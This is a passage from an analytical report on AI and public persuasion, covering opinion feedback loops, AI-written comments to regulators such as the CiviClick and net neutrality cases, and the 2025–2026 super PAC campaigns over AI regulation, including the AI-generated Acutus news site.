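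The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models on a public website, and measured the variety of ideas in the users' own messages. On morality, politics and religion, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety also turned downward on each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, as the theory predicts. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, variety fell on all six of their measures, but only two of these declines were statistically significant.

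A new version of a chatbot could also change what people type because it answers differently, even if it has learned nothing from its users. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why variety dropped, and they call their evidence preliminary. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the answers people see.

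### A worked example of the loop

A simple equation shows how competition, forgetting and feedback combine. Let x be the accumulated shift in average opinion, in points on the 0–100 scale. In each ten-month period, campaigns add a new effect u, which is what remains after rivals have replied. A share r of the old shift persists, and feedback returns a further share g. Then

x(next) = (r + g)x + u

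The 2026 experiments found a persistence of about 14% after ten months, so 0.15 is a reasonable value for r. Suppose that u is 2 points. This is a large effect for a whole population. About 16% of the public would need to have a conversation like those in the experiments every ten months, with no reply from the other side. The shift stops growing when each period's losses equal the new effect, which happens at

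x = u ÷ (1 − r − g)

as long as r + g is less than 1. Starting from zero, the results are:

| Share returned by feedback (g) | Shift after 50 months | Shift after ten years | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.75 | 8.2 | 14.4 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 24 | Never |

Without feedback, ten years of campaigning shift opinion hardly more than the latest campaign alone. With g at 0.5, the shift is more than twice as large but still levels off. Once r + g reaches 1, the shift in the equation grows without limit. Real opinion can't go past 100, so in practice the shift would grow until something outside the equation stopped it, such as a shortage of people left to persuade.

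Early on, a loop that settles looks much like one that doesn't. After 50 months, the shifts for g = 0.75 and g = 0.85 are less than 2 points apart. By the time they are clearly different, legislators may have written several laws in response to the changed debate.

The value of g also determines how much protection competition gives. If rivals offset each other completely, u is zero, and any earlier shift fades as long as r + g is below 1. If r + g were 1.1, an early lead of one point would grow to about three points in ten years, even if the campaigns had been evenly matched ever since. But g could also be negative, because the public might notice a one-sided campaign and turn against it, or a party that sees opinion moving away from it might raise more money and fight harder.

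A large shift would not prove feedback, because r may not stay the same. The equation assumes that each ten-month period removes another 85% of whatever is left. But the part of an effect that survives the first ten months may be what people have really accepted. If that part never faded, each old campaign would leave behind 0.3 points. After ten years, the total would be 5.3 points without any feedback, close to the 5.7 points that the equation gives for g = 0.5. Following the same participants for several years would show how much the remaining effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that researchers have yet to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, so u may change as well.

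### How researchers could measure the feedback

Nobody has measured g. The evidence on AI text, narrowing and flattery shows ways a change could feed back, but these add to g only if they return the same change that a campaign made. Suppose a campaign turns people against a price cap, while chatbots go on describing the cap as before. People who ask chatbots about it might drift back to their old view, so the chatbots would reduce g. If the chatbots had always leaned against the cap, they would push opinion in one direction however the debate went, and that push belongs in u. Chatbots raise g only when the debate changes what they tell people. Even an accurate count of AI-written pages can't distinguish these cases.

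Researchers could measure the part of g that works through neighbours and local news by randomising whole towns. They would run a campaign in some towns and not in others, then stop it. If opinion in the campaign towns moved by 4 points at first and 1.4 points remained ten months later, r + g would be 0.35. Researchers would also deliver the campaign to people scattered across other towns, where few of their neighbours would hear it, to measure how much of the effect persists without local feedback. If 0.15 of the initial effect remained in this group, local feedback would be 0.2. The experiment would need many towns, because opinion in each would also change for unrelated reasons.

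This design would miss feedback through national news and AI models, because people in every town share them. Developers could measure the feedback through models by training two versions of the same model, one with recent web text and one without, and asking both about issues on which public debate had recently changed. They could then give each version to a random group of users and compare the groups' opinions some months later. An outside researcher could approximate the first step more cheaply by putting the same policy questions to every new release and recording whether the answers follow the polls. Public events can change both the answers and the polls, so the most informative questions would be those on which a campaign changed opinion while the facts stayed the same.

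## What officials can learn from comments and letters written with AI

A campaign can influence a rule without changing anyone's opinion if it changes what officials believe the public thinks. Officials form that belief partly from polls and partly from the comments and letters people send them. US federal agencies generally have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and legislators hear from constituents about pending bills. Governments also invite comments on AI policy, as the White House did before it published its AI Action Plan.

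### Why effort carries information

A letter can show what the writer thinks, why, and how much they care. Officials judge how much a writer cares mostly by the effort the letter took. Someone who spends an evening writing about a bus route probably needs the bus. Answering a poll question about the route takes only a few seconds, so it shows less about how much the bus matters to that person.

Suppose a council plans to close a clinic. A hundred residents would each spend an hour opposing the closure, and another 2,000 would spend only five minutes. If a letter takes an hour to write, the council receives 100 letters. If a chatbot cuts that to five minutes, the council receives 2,100. Every sender is real and sincere, but a council that reads the letters as it used to will conclude that 2,100 residents feel strongly, when only 100 do. If it learns to discount letters, those 100 will have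 to show how much the clinic matters to them in a way that still takes effort, such as coming to a meeting.

Long before chatbots, advocacy groups offered letters that supporters could send with one click. But those letters usually had identical wording, so officials could group them and treat them as a petition. AI can write each supporter a letter with its own wording and reasons, and an official can't easily tell it from one the supporter spent an evening writing. AI can also recruit the senders, as it did in the British petition experiments.

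The effort people put into writing to officials has always depended on their free time and skill as well as their concern. A retired lawyer can complain about a minor nuisance in 20 minutes, while a cleaner who struggles with written English may say nothing about a rule that threatens her job. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes how AI can reduce the work of understanding official rules and filling in forms, and the emotional toll of dealing with a bureaucracy. Similarly, the planner Kelly Hickler writes in Planning Magazine that online comments let officials hear from carers, shift workers and disabled people who can't easily attend a meeting. AI could therefore make the people who write to officials more representative of the public, even as each letter reveals less about how strongly its sender feels.

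### The net neutrality comments

People were already faking comments on a huge scale before language models were good enough to write them. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It went ahead with the repeal. In 2021, the New York attorney general's office concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to submit 7.7 million under invented names.

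Only about 6% of the comments were unique, according to *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that regulators discovered a covert campaign of more than a million comments only because hundreds of thousands of them were so similar. A language model could now word each comment differently. Investigators could still check when the comments arrived, which computers sent them and whether the people named as senders knew about them, but this takes longer than searching for repeated text.

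### Letters to state legislators

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices treated AI-written letters differently. In 2020, they sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to some 7,200 US state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. On three issues, legislators were about equally likely to answer either kind. On the other three, the response rate for AI-written emails was lower, but only by about two percentage points on average.

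A reply is an indirect measure of whether an office believes a letter, because the office might answer one it suspects or ignore one it believes. Answering also doesn't commit the legislator to anything. Today's models write much better than GPT-3, which would make their letters harder to spot, but the people who open the mail have also become more suspicious.

A caseworker for a British MP, quoted in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), says that half of her office's emails now involve AI, and that they are denser and harder to make sense of. The head of an association of council lawyers says that a typical complaint has grown from about two pages to about 20. Some AI-written letters cite laws from other countries, and some letters to employers leave out what the complainant wants. These are the impressions of people who handle the letters, not counts. Councils recognise AI by length, bullet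 points and stock phrases, so they will miss shorter AI-written letters and may mistake the work of a person who likes bullet points for AI.

AI can thus shift work from the writer to the reader. Another MP's office has stopped answering messages from one-click campaigns so it can concentrate on individual letters, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it works only if the office can tell campaign messages from individual letters.

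### The Southern California air-quality case

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board considered two rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric heating and put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract only a handful of comments, but more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules arrived before the vote. The board rejected the rules 7–5, then voted 7–4 to consider milder options, as Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported.

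The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had contacted over half a million people from its database. If all the emails were genuine, at most one in 25 of those people sent one.

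Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one of the emails thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted, and that several came from the same CiviClick address under different names. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that those three might have forgotten.

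The agency correctly said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion about the whole batch. Even if the five replies were a random sample, the share of named senders who would deny knowing about their letter could be between about 15% and 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, since people alarmed to find their name on a stranger's letter have more reason to reply. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, the agency would need about 96 replies, which would mean contacting about 3,300 people at the same response rate. Even then, the replies might be unrepresentative.

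It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. The newspaper first reported that the AI-powered platform had generated them. After publication, Clevinger said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though CiviClick was using it to write letters in others. He cited confidentiality agreements in refusing to explain how the company had produced the letters or found the senders. For the board, whether the named senders consented matters more than whether AI wrote the letters. A letter written by AI is still evidence of a resident's opinion if the resident read and approved it, while a forged letter is not, even if a person wrote it.

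Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink and CiviClick also claimed credit, but they sell this kind of campaign. The board had other reasons to hesitate. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a US attorney had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and that about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, board members from Orange County put the cost at $7 billion and credited "an effort to educate the public" for the result. The vote would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides, so the emails could have decided it, but nobody can show that they did.

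In a far smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, a software company that uses AI sent the regional air district at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). The letters raised concerns about the cost of a rule to phase out gas water heaters, and the district's staff later recommended delaying the rule by a year. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters sent in their names. The council denied using AI. Chevron gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but the council would not say what the money was for. Even 85 letters can look like widespread public concern to an official who normally hears from five people.

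Both cases led to calls for an investigation. In the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), Mary Nichols, who chaired California's state air board for 17 years, asked prosecutors to look for fraud and identity theft. She wrote that her board had used comments about cost to make its rules cheaper to follow, so forged comments could undermine advice that regulators need. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* reports that 22 state and local officials made a similar request to the attorney general and four district attorneys. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, sent their letter. Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since. The clearest result so far is a new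 state law.

### Remedies and their costs

Officials need to know whether the person named on a letter agreed to it, and they would like to know how much that person cares. Most remedies help with only one of these problems.

| Remedy | Does it stop forged letters? | Does it show how much people care? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Mostly | No | Deters people who lack documents or fear being identified |
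| Confirmation by the sender | Often | Slightly, since it takes an extra step | Loses genuine senders who don't finish |
| Weighing reasons over numbers | No, but forging many letters gains less | No | Takes expert staff time |
| Random samples of citizens | Yes, because officials choose whom to ask | Yes, if they ask | Expensive, and likely to miss people with rare knowledge |

#### Checking who sent a letter

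Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the government services most exposed to AI-written requests. They collected 84 cases in 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests, but could not show how much of each surge AI had caused. Fees and in-person requirements are quicker to introduce, but they keep out people with little money or time, whom AI could otherwise help. Identity checks can also exclude people, such as a tenant who doesn't want to criticise her landlord's plans under a verified name.

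An agency can instead send each person a copy of their letter and ask them to confirm it. This would also catch mistakes by the software, such as when one letter-writing tool in 2026 turned a writer's support for a lawsuit into opposition. An identity check would have missed that error because a real person sent the letter. But a forger can supply an email address he controls, so the agency needs another way to reach the person, such as a letter to their home. Only 3% of people answered when the South Coast agency wrote to them afterwards, so it would probably do better to ask for confirmation before it accepts a comment.

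A web form could ask people to choose "support" or "oppose" before they paste in their letter, so that staff could query any letter that contradicts the choice. The South Coast agency has considered a secure portal, and the Bay Area district has said it may replace emailed comments with a website.

#### Weighing reasons over numbers

Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US administrative law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both men used to read public comments in federal jobs, and they warn that a large total can hide the few comments with information that would improve a rule. For example, a letter from a plumber explaining why a heat pump won't fit in certain flats would help the agency, but 1,000 copies of it would add little.

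Comment totals have been unreliable for reasons unrelated to AI. Until September 2026, the form on regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented. The site added that number, up to 999,999, to its public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe raising one count from 310 to over a million in a test. News reports had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000.

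Officials need time to read the reasons people give in their comments, and AI can invent those reasons. One staff member spending two minutes on each of 20,000 emails would need about 17 working weeks. Some agencies now use AI to help. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. But agencies must be able to give reasons for their decisions, and they generally can't explain how an AI system reached its conclusions. If the software misreads a plumber's specific objection as general opposition, the agency loses the most useful part of her comment.

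Legislators can't so easily ignore how many letters they receive. They answer to voters, and many of their decisions depend on what people want as well as on whether a rule would work.

#### Asking a random sample

Officials who want to know what the public thinks can ask a random sample, in a poll or a citizens' assembly, and sending more letters wouldn't change the result. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents could have estimated opposition to the South Coast rules to within about three percentage points and measured how much each person cared. AI agents can contaminate online surveys, so the agency would do better to recruit people by post or in person.

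A poll of a random sample can't replace open comments, because it will usually miss a problem that affects very few people. If one resident in 10,000 has a medical device that a rule would make unusable, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including any of those residents. An open consultation lets all of them comment. Officials could use the poll to judge how widespread an opinion is and the comments to find problems they hadn't thought of.

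#### California's SB 1159

Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 soon after the newspaper's report on CiviClick. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI is not entitled to three minutes at the school board meeting". The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reproduces the text. The law bans anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. It also excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" in the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking.

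People may still use AI for their own letters, as long as they write roughly as much and as often as an ordinary person would. Guidance from Britain's information regulator likewise treats an AI-drafted request for public records as valid. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the California bill because they thought it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud, according to a state Assembly analysis. The analysis proposed amendments to protect people's use of AI, and the final law includes such protection.

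CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies. The new ban covers only false representations made with AI. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the South Coast emails, the ban might not have applied to them even if some were forged, and prosecutors would have needed another law, such as one on fraud or identity theft. Agencies will also have to decide what counts as ordinary participation. Even without a chatbot, a campaigner who writes to every board in her county each week participates far more than most people.

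## The 2025–2026 campaigns over AI regulation in the United States

The California disputes were about gas appliances, but in the 2026 congressional elections AI regulation became the subject of large campaigns. These campaigns are the closest thing so far to a test of the whole feedback loop. Companies and investors with a stake in the rules paid for much of the campaigning on both sides, and at least one contractor used AI. But most of the money went to ordinary adverts, so the campaigns are better evidence about money in AI policy than about AI persuasion.

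### Two networks of donors

Both sides worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The first, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties and opposing those it thought were holding the industry back. It wants light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the group said it wanted a national framework that would create jobs, beat China and protect children.

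Leading the Future's main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Together they gave $125 million, according to election filings examined in Koltai's (2026) Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, is a dark-money group, which means it can pay for political advocacy without naming its donors.

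Public First, which calls for stronger safeguards, started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Its founders include Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is another dark-money group, which funds a super PAC for each party (Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values) and a bipartisan one. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million by June 2026 and $40 million by November. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for The Intercept, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own.

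Anthropic and OpenAI have each put some distance between themselves and the network people associate with them.

Anthropic gave to Public First Action on the condition that its money not be used to influence federal elections. The group sent its super PACs about $24 million, by Koltai's figures. If it kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, whom it does not name. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that can use Anthropic's money for polling and policy work can spend more of its other donations on elections.

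OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was consulted when the super PAC was being set up, but said he had no current involvement.

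OpenAI's narrow claim that the company itself gave no money may well be true, but it doesn't settle how much influence OpenAI's leaders had, and legislators may not care about the distinction. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, the AI policy strategist Dave Kasten wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

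### Acutus, a news site written by AI

The clearest example of AI use in these campaigns was a website called The Wire by Acutus. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter writing about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already gave the article's full title, used a loaded framing and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies.

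In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston describes a site that launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in under four months without naming a reporter or editor. He ran all 94 through Pangram's AI detector, which classified 69% as fully AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written, and three articles as human-written.

The site's code was stronger evidence than the detectors, which make mistakes. It contained a form for creating articles, with a box for giving the AI background information and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Elsewhere, the code referred to an "AI interviewer", which would explain why Calvin couldn't have a phone call. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor, had answered questions from Acutus and told his LinkedIn followers that independent journalists produced it.

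The site also left its editing records publicly accessible. An automated reviewer checked each draft for problems such as inaccurate quotations and weak sources. A person or a program then marked the problems as resolved. The median time from the first resolution to the last was 44 seconds, and the median time from the last resolution to publication was 10 seconds. The site published 42 of the 94 articles even though the reviewer's final verdict was that they needed revision.

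Johnston traced the site to a campaign firm through several connections. Only four posts on X had ever linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote one of them and shared another. Acutus had quoted Hynes as an expert, and its articles often favoured his firm's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. About 15% of the site's articles were about AI, and these tended to criticise Anthropic and states that regulate AI.

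These links were circumstantial, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called them "not a smoking gun". A firm with many clients could have run the site mainly for other clients. Leading the Future then confirmed part of the story, that a contractor working for the super PAC had used Acutus. It wrote that it had not known about the platform until the article appeared, that a third-party vendor seemed to have used it "without our knowledge", and that it had dismissed the vendor. Nobody has shown that the super PAC's leaders ordered the articles, or that OpenAI had any part in them.

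Acutus failed as mass persuasion. It had almost no traffic and stopped publishing after the exposure, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). This fits the sceptics' argument that cheap writing doesn't bring readers, though a site like this can still do harm without them. One article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, over remarks on his podcast about people burning down data centres. Acutus reported that it had contacted the clients of his unrelated video business to ask whether they would keep working with him. Johnston also found files that welcomed AI crawlers, the programs that collect text for chatbots, and described the site to them as independent journalism. It is unknown whether any chatbot repeated the site's claims.

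### Paid influencers, invented opponents and a bought mailing list

Other methods were deceptive to varying degrees but didn't depend on AI. In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. She learned of the campaign when a marketing agency offered to include her in it. In the sample script, which Tech Oversight (2026) reproduced in a press release, the speaker worries that China could get "personal data from me and my kids".

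An earlier phase had used lifestyle influencers to praise American innovation. One influencer with 1.4 million Instagram followers labelled her post as an advert but didn't say who paid for it. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* found that she later added Build American AI's name.

A larger set of campaigns became public after the election. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to share articles about AI. The evidence was a chain of tracking links leading back to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. Most of the posts had no sponsorship label, but one had a label that named Build American AI.

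These campaigns didn't all serve one company or network. Many attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", and others supported sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Some had links to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group close to the Trump administration. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* notes that there is no conclusive evidence that Nvidia paid for any of them.

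One method was to invent an opponent. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked Build American AI to two X accounts that argued with each other and began posting about AI on the same day in October 2025. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI. "Jonathan Doomer" posed as one of them, a man who had quit his job to warn the world. One "Jonathan Doomer" post combined a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later, somebody attacked the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and people associated with the super PAC blamed such attacks on the inflammatory language of AI's critics.

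Build American AI admitted in June that an outside vendor had run several of the accounts that Lorenz and Johnston exposed. Astroturfing usually fakes support for the sponsor's position. Here the vendor posed as the sponsor's opponents, which could make a legislator think that people who want AI rules are dangerous, even if the legislator's view of the rules didn't change. We don't know how many people saw the posts or believed them.

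Build American AI also ran adverts to recruit supporters. Transformer calculated in *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on sign-up adverts by early March 2026 and collected at least 500,000 names, at roughly a dollar each. The group called these people "grassroots" advocates, and Leading the Future's leaders later put their number close to a million.

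Many of the supporters were probably real people, but signing up took little effort, and some may have misunderstood what they were joining. One advert read "Congress must act now", while the letter the group drafted for supporters to send asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

### Undisclosed money on the pro-regulation side

Public First's main problem is hidden donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported early in the campaign that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs. Build American AI also hides its donors, but at that time Public First Action was the only dark-money group in the AI dispute passing money to super PACs. Voters could see that the money came from Public First Action, but not who had donated it. This is legal and common in US politics, but awkward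 for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue.

Public First Action has presented its work as a fight against "Big Tech", which could also mislead people, because its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion at the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups have also backed influencer videos. Paying for videos isn't deceptive if viewers can see who paid.

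No one appears to have found a fake news site or a set of invented opponents on the AI safety side. This is some evidence that the two sides behave differently, but The Midas Project, which exists to investigate AI companies, found most of the cases on the industry side. A group that investigated AI safety organisations as persistently might find more.

### Adverts that avoided the subject

Both sides spent most of their money on adverts for and against candidates. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks told each party's voters what they probably wanted to hear. Leading the Future funded both Think Big, which praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran adverts in Texas that seemed friendly to Trump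 for a Republican candidate and critical of him for a Democrat. None of these adverts mentioned AI.

Each advert may have been accurate about its candidate, but a voter who saw one couldn't have guessed that the sponsor's main concern was AI regulation, or taken that interest into account. The crypto industry had used the same approach in 2024. It makes sense for a group with an unpopular cause but is harder to explain for Public First, since polls show broad support for AI safeguards. Perhaps both networks' consultants thought other subjects would win more votes.

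Payments through intermediary companies also make it hard to tell which firms made Leading the Future's adverts, and how much of the work they did with AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint by the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, alleging that Think Big and American Mission sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies whose official addresses were mail centres. By late October, the network had routed more than $30 million through such companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis.

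### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks mostly stayed out of each other's races, so voters seldom heard from both. The main exception was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, a state legislator and former data scientist, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents promptly.

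Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores. The Los Angeles Times described adverts that linked him to the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had once supported him, and that asked whether he should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". Other adverts attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, although one of Palantir's founders was among Leading the Future's backers. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and its adverts praised him for the RAISE Act. A separate super PAC, funded mostly by one employee of Anthropic and one of OpenAI, spent at least another $1.7 million to help him.

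Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). So the voters didn't choose an opponent of AI regulation, and the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. The attacks may have caused Bores's defeat, or he may have lost to a strong rival in a crowded field. One race with no comparison group isn't enough to separate these explanations.

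Leading the Future defeated Bores but lost further funding from two donors. Brockman had planned to give the group a second $25 million, about three times what it spent against Bores, but dropped the plan after OpenAI employees objected. The investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, announced that he would not give again. In this feedback loop, the reaction to one campaign reduced the money for the next. Around the time of the primary, the group also endorsed the RAISE Act, the law Bores had sponsored. Transformer noted that this brought the group closer to OpenAI's changing position.

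### How the spending totals fit together

Published figures for the networks' spending range from $37 million to well over $100 million. They cover different periods and groups:

| Spending | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $37 million | Both networks, congressional races up to June 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats, whole cycle | Stan |
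| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, midterms | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First, midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

The last two figures add up to about $117 million, far more than the $79 million. Part of the difference is spending on state races, including at least $2 million by Leading the Future on Florida's election for governor. Public First's own count probably also includes work that doesn't appear in federal records as spending on a candidate. Adding Leading the Future's payments to Think Big's spending would count the same money twice.

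Leading the Future's income is also uncertain. In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the network said it had raised more than $140 million, but NDTV Profit described that sum as committed, which could include promises that donors never kept. Even the $125 million in Koltai's account is about $50 million more than the combined total of the network's known election spending and the roughly $20 million it had left in November. Staff, consultants and a $10 million campaign for preemption would explain some of the gap.

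### Why the win counts mislead

By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But Leading the Future's record is weak evidence that its spending changed results, because it had supported many candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance should expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect.

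Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Since this happened to both networks' candidates, a national swing against Republicans explains the losses better than voters' views on AI policy do.

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign. The nickname may have helped Andrews, but Republicans also lost close races elsewhere.

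Backing a winning candidate doesn't guarantee a friendly legislator or governor. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported in Florida, endorsed state AI regulation. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, called for federal guardrails. Public First may have chosen more reliable allies. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, both won seats in the House with its help.

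### What voters thought of AI

Public opinion of AI did not improve during the campaign. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. An earlier Heatmap News poll, cited by Common Dreams, found that Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%. That margin had widened by 49 points in a year, so opinion must have been almost evenly divided before that. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures by Stan's count, while NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions.

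Only a small part of the tens of millions of dollars in pro-industry spending, such as the influencer videos and Build American AI's adverts, tried to make people like AI. Other adverts did things like call a candidate a MAGA warrior, so the growing hostility to AI doesn't show that the spending failed. Opinion might have become even more hostile without the part that did promote AI. Public First can't take credit for the change either, since most of its adverts also avoided the subject.

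Events outside the campaigns probably mattered more. People were worried about electricity, water and jobs, and a series of cyberattacks that used AI added to the alarm. The 49-point swing in the margin is much larger than any effect researchers have found from adverts. Opposition to a data centre also doesn't imply support for Public First's agenda, since someone can object to a data centre nearby and have no opinion on safety tests for AI models.

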